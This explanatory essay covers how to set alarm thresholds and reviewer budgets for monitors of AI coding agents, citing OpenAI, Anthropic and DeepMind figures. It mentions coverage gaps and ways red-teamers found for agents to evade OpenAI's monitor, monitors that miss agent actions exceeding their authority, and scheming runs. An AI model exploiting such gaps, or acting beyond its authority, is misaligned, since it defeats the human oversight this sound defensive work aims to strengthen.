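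In the bell-curve example, where harmful runs score three standard deviations higher, the odds that a run is harmful reach 40 times their starting value at a score about 2.7 standard deviations above the harmless average. Setting the threshold at that score would produce about 3,200 alarms a day, six of them true. Reviewing them all would cost about $64,000 a day and prevent about $300,000 of damage, even though more than 99% of the alarms would be false. A threshold strict enough to make 90% of alarms true would catch only about one harmful run every 45 days.

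This is a serious objection to limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) when harm is rare and reviews take little effort. The FDR matters more when nobody checks an alarm before acting on it, for example if each alarm automatically suspends a user's account. When a false alarm causes one retry, the number of unnecessary retries depends on the false alarm rate per step. If an alarm withdraws a model version from the whole company, the operator will care most about the average run length.

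The cost rule depends on accurate estimates. If harmful runs were a tenth as common as the company believed, only about 235 reviews a day would be worthwhile, not 3,200.

### From reviewer hours to a daily budget

Most companies can't hire reviewers whenever the cost rule justifies another review. Ten people who each read for six hours a day, at 10 minutes per alarm, can handle 360 alarms. Suppose the company sends them the 360 highest-scoring runs each day. This fixes the number of alarms, but the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false and the power all vary:

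| Day | False alarms | True alarms | False alarm rate per run | Share of alarms that are false | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 1,000,000 runs, 10 harmful | 356 | 4 | 0.036% | 99% | 35% |
| No harmful runs | 360 | 0 | 0.036% | 100% | n/a |
| Twice the traffic, 20 harmful runs | 354 | 6 | 0.018% | 98% | 28% |
| Attack: 1,000 harmful runs | 114 | 246 | 0.011% | 32% | 25% |
| New tool raises harmless scores by one standard deviation | 359 | 1 | 0.036% | nearly 100% | 8% |

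During the attack, most alarms are true, but reviewers see only a quarter of the harmful runs. A company can prepare for such days by training other staff to help with reviews.

The company can also use the budget to check whether it has enough reviewers. On an ordinary day, the lowest-scoring of the 360 runs has about a one in 350 chance of being harmful. Reviewing it prevents about $140 of damage on average and costs $20, so by the cost rule the company should hire more reviewers. It would need about 88 to handle every alarm worth reviewing.

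When harms differ in size, reviewers should start with the runs that have the largest expected damage. Anthropic has graded harm in coding sessions on a scale from 0 (such as an overwritten scratch file) to 10 (such as a leak of a company's entire source code). A run with a 0.1% chance of a $1 million leak should come before one with a 20% chance of a $500 mistake.

Filling the whole budget also slows reviews down. Suppose alarms arrive at random and a single reviewer takes 10 minutes per alarm on average, with widely varying times. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the time, queueing theory gives an average wait of 10 × u / (1 − u) minutes. The wait is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 90 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. An operator who needs a quick response therefore has to leave some of the reviewer's time free.

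### What OpenAI's alert counts reveal

OpenAI uses a language model to read its internal coding agents' runs after they end and send suspicious ones to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

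That is about seven moderate alerts a day, a light load for a review team. If there were at least 20 million runs, at most one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, so the false alarm rate at that severity was at most about 0.005% per run. We can't tell from the counts what share of the alerts were false. Many came from OpenAI staff provoking misbehavior as a test, so even a high share of correct alerts would be weak evidence of high precision in ordinary use.

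The lack of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is reasonably likely to catch a scheming run. If it had a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, five scheming runs would have produced at least one alert 97% of the time. If the chance were only 10%, it would take 29 scheming runs to reach a 95% chance of an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic.

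The company reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. It recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates. A company could do well on the first measure by sending everything to review, so it should also publish the number of alerts.

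A monitor also misses whatever it never reads. If it covers 90% of runs and catches 80% of the harmful ones it reads, its overall power is 72%. In March 2026, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic below 0.1%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system that summer by one employee each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, who had access to OpenAI's code and staff. The testers found that nearly all internal coding traffic was eligible for monitoring, but that there were larger gaps in coverage across all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). They also found ways that agents could evade the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards,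 but they haven't checked the fixes.

Synthetic attacks can give a misleading miss rate too. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed from almost none to nearly a quarter of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Miss rates may also go out of date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

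### Published rates at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's misuse classifiers block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on production traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. Both figures include correct flags, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly flagged.

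In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates, with the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic weighted 10 times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

These weights might suggest that Google considers a false alarm worse than a miss. But they apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If a share π of requests are attacks, the average cost per request is

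(1 − π) × F × false alarm rate + π × M × miss rate.

A weight ratio of 10 then means that M/F = (1 − π) / (10π). This ratio makes a miss about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 100,000 is an attack, but only about 10 times as bad if one in 100 is.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests in their tests, and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. They deliberately made the test data different from the training data, so these aren't production rates.

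Research monitors can tolerate many more false alarms than deployed ones. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) set a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs. That rate works for comparing how well models hide a secret side task, but at a million innocent runs a day it would produce 50,000 false alarms daily.

Claude Code's false alarm rate of 0.4% per action also depends on the mix of work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how risky and far-reaching the agent's actions could be. The system blocked 19.8% of harmless actions, about 50 times Anthropic's figure for real traffic, and missed 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project folder. Among the kinds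 of action the classifier does check, the system still missed 70% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue can also affect people who approve an agent's actions. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the system replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

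The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. The drop over time may also be due to people who approve everything quickly getting through more requests. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is large. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

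In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. But 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the chance that it leads someone to turn the monitor off.

Reviewer fatigue can cause a larger alarm budget to stop fewer harmful runs. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of true alarms when they get 360 alarms a day, but only 40% when they get 3,200. In the bell-curve example, they would stop about 2.8 harmful runs a day with the smaller budget and 2.4 with the larger one. The cost rule leaves out this effect because it applies to each alarm separately.

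Professional reviewers may tire at a different rate than developers, so a company has to measure that rate. It can occasionally add a known harmful run to the review queue, much as the experiment did with dangerous commands, and record how often reviewers escalate it.

### Cheap monitors that feed stricter ones

Companies can reduce the load on reviewers by having a sensitive monitor that is cheap to run pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. If the first stage flags a share f₁ of harmless cases and the second confirms a share f₂ of those flags, the final false alarm rate is f₁ × f₂. The share of harmful cases caught also multiplies across stages, so each extra stage can lose some true alarms.

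In Claude Code, the second stage confirms about 5% of the first stage's mistaken blocks and 89% of its correct ones. The actions it clears include about 10.4% of all harmful actions and 8.1% of all harmless ones, so a cleared action is only about 1.3 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If one checked action in a million were harmful, letting cleared actions through would be right under the cost rule even if a miss were 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken block. The 1.3 figure is rough because it relies on 52 real cases of harm. In Anthropic's test on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

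Tiers also reduce computing costs. In one version of Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a second model that was about three times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. Their system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

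Adding stages makes it harder to know how much harm the system misses. OpenAI's current internal system has four automated layers, from activation probes to an automated investigation, before people respond. If each layer of such a system passed on 90% of the harmful runs it received, only 66% would reach a person. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors for internal agents flag synthetic attacks without reporting how many of those attacks get past the later filters to human review.

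Security teams face the same problem with intrusion alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as a final filter before human analysts. In several designs, the filter kept false alarms low by discarding real attacks, which reduced the share detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In the recommended design, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day in one test environment without discarding any attacks.

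The recommended design worked better partly because the model couldn't dismiss the most serious alerts. Some types of alert, such as attempts to read stored passwords, went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. Across three test environments, 102 of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages detected reached analysts this way, and the other 25 depended on the model's decision.
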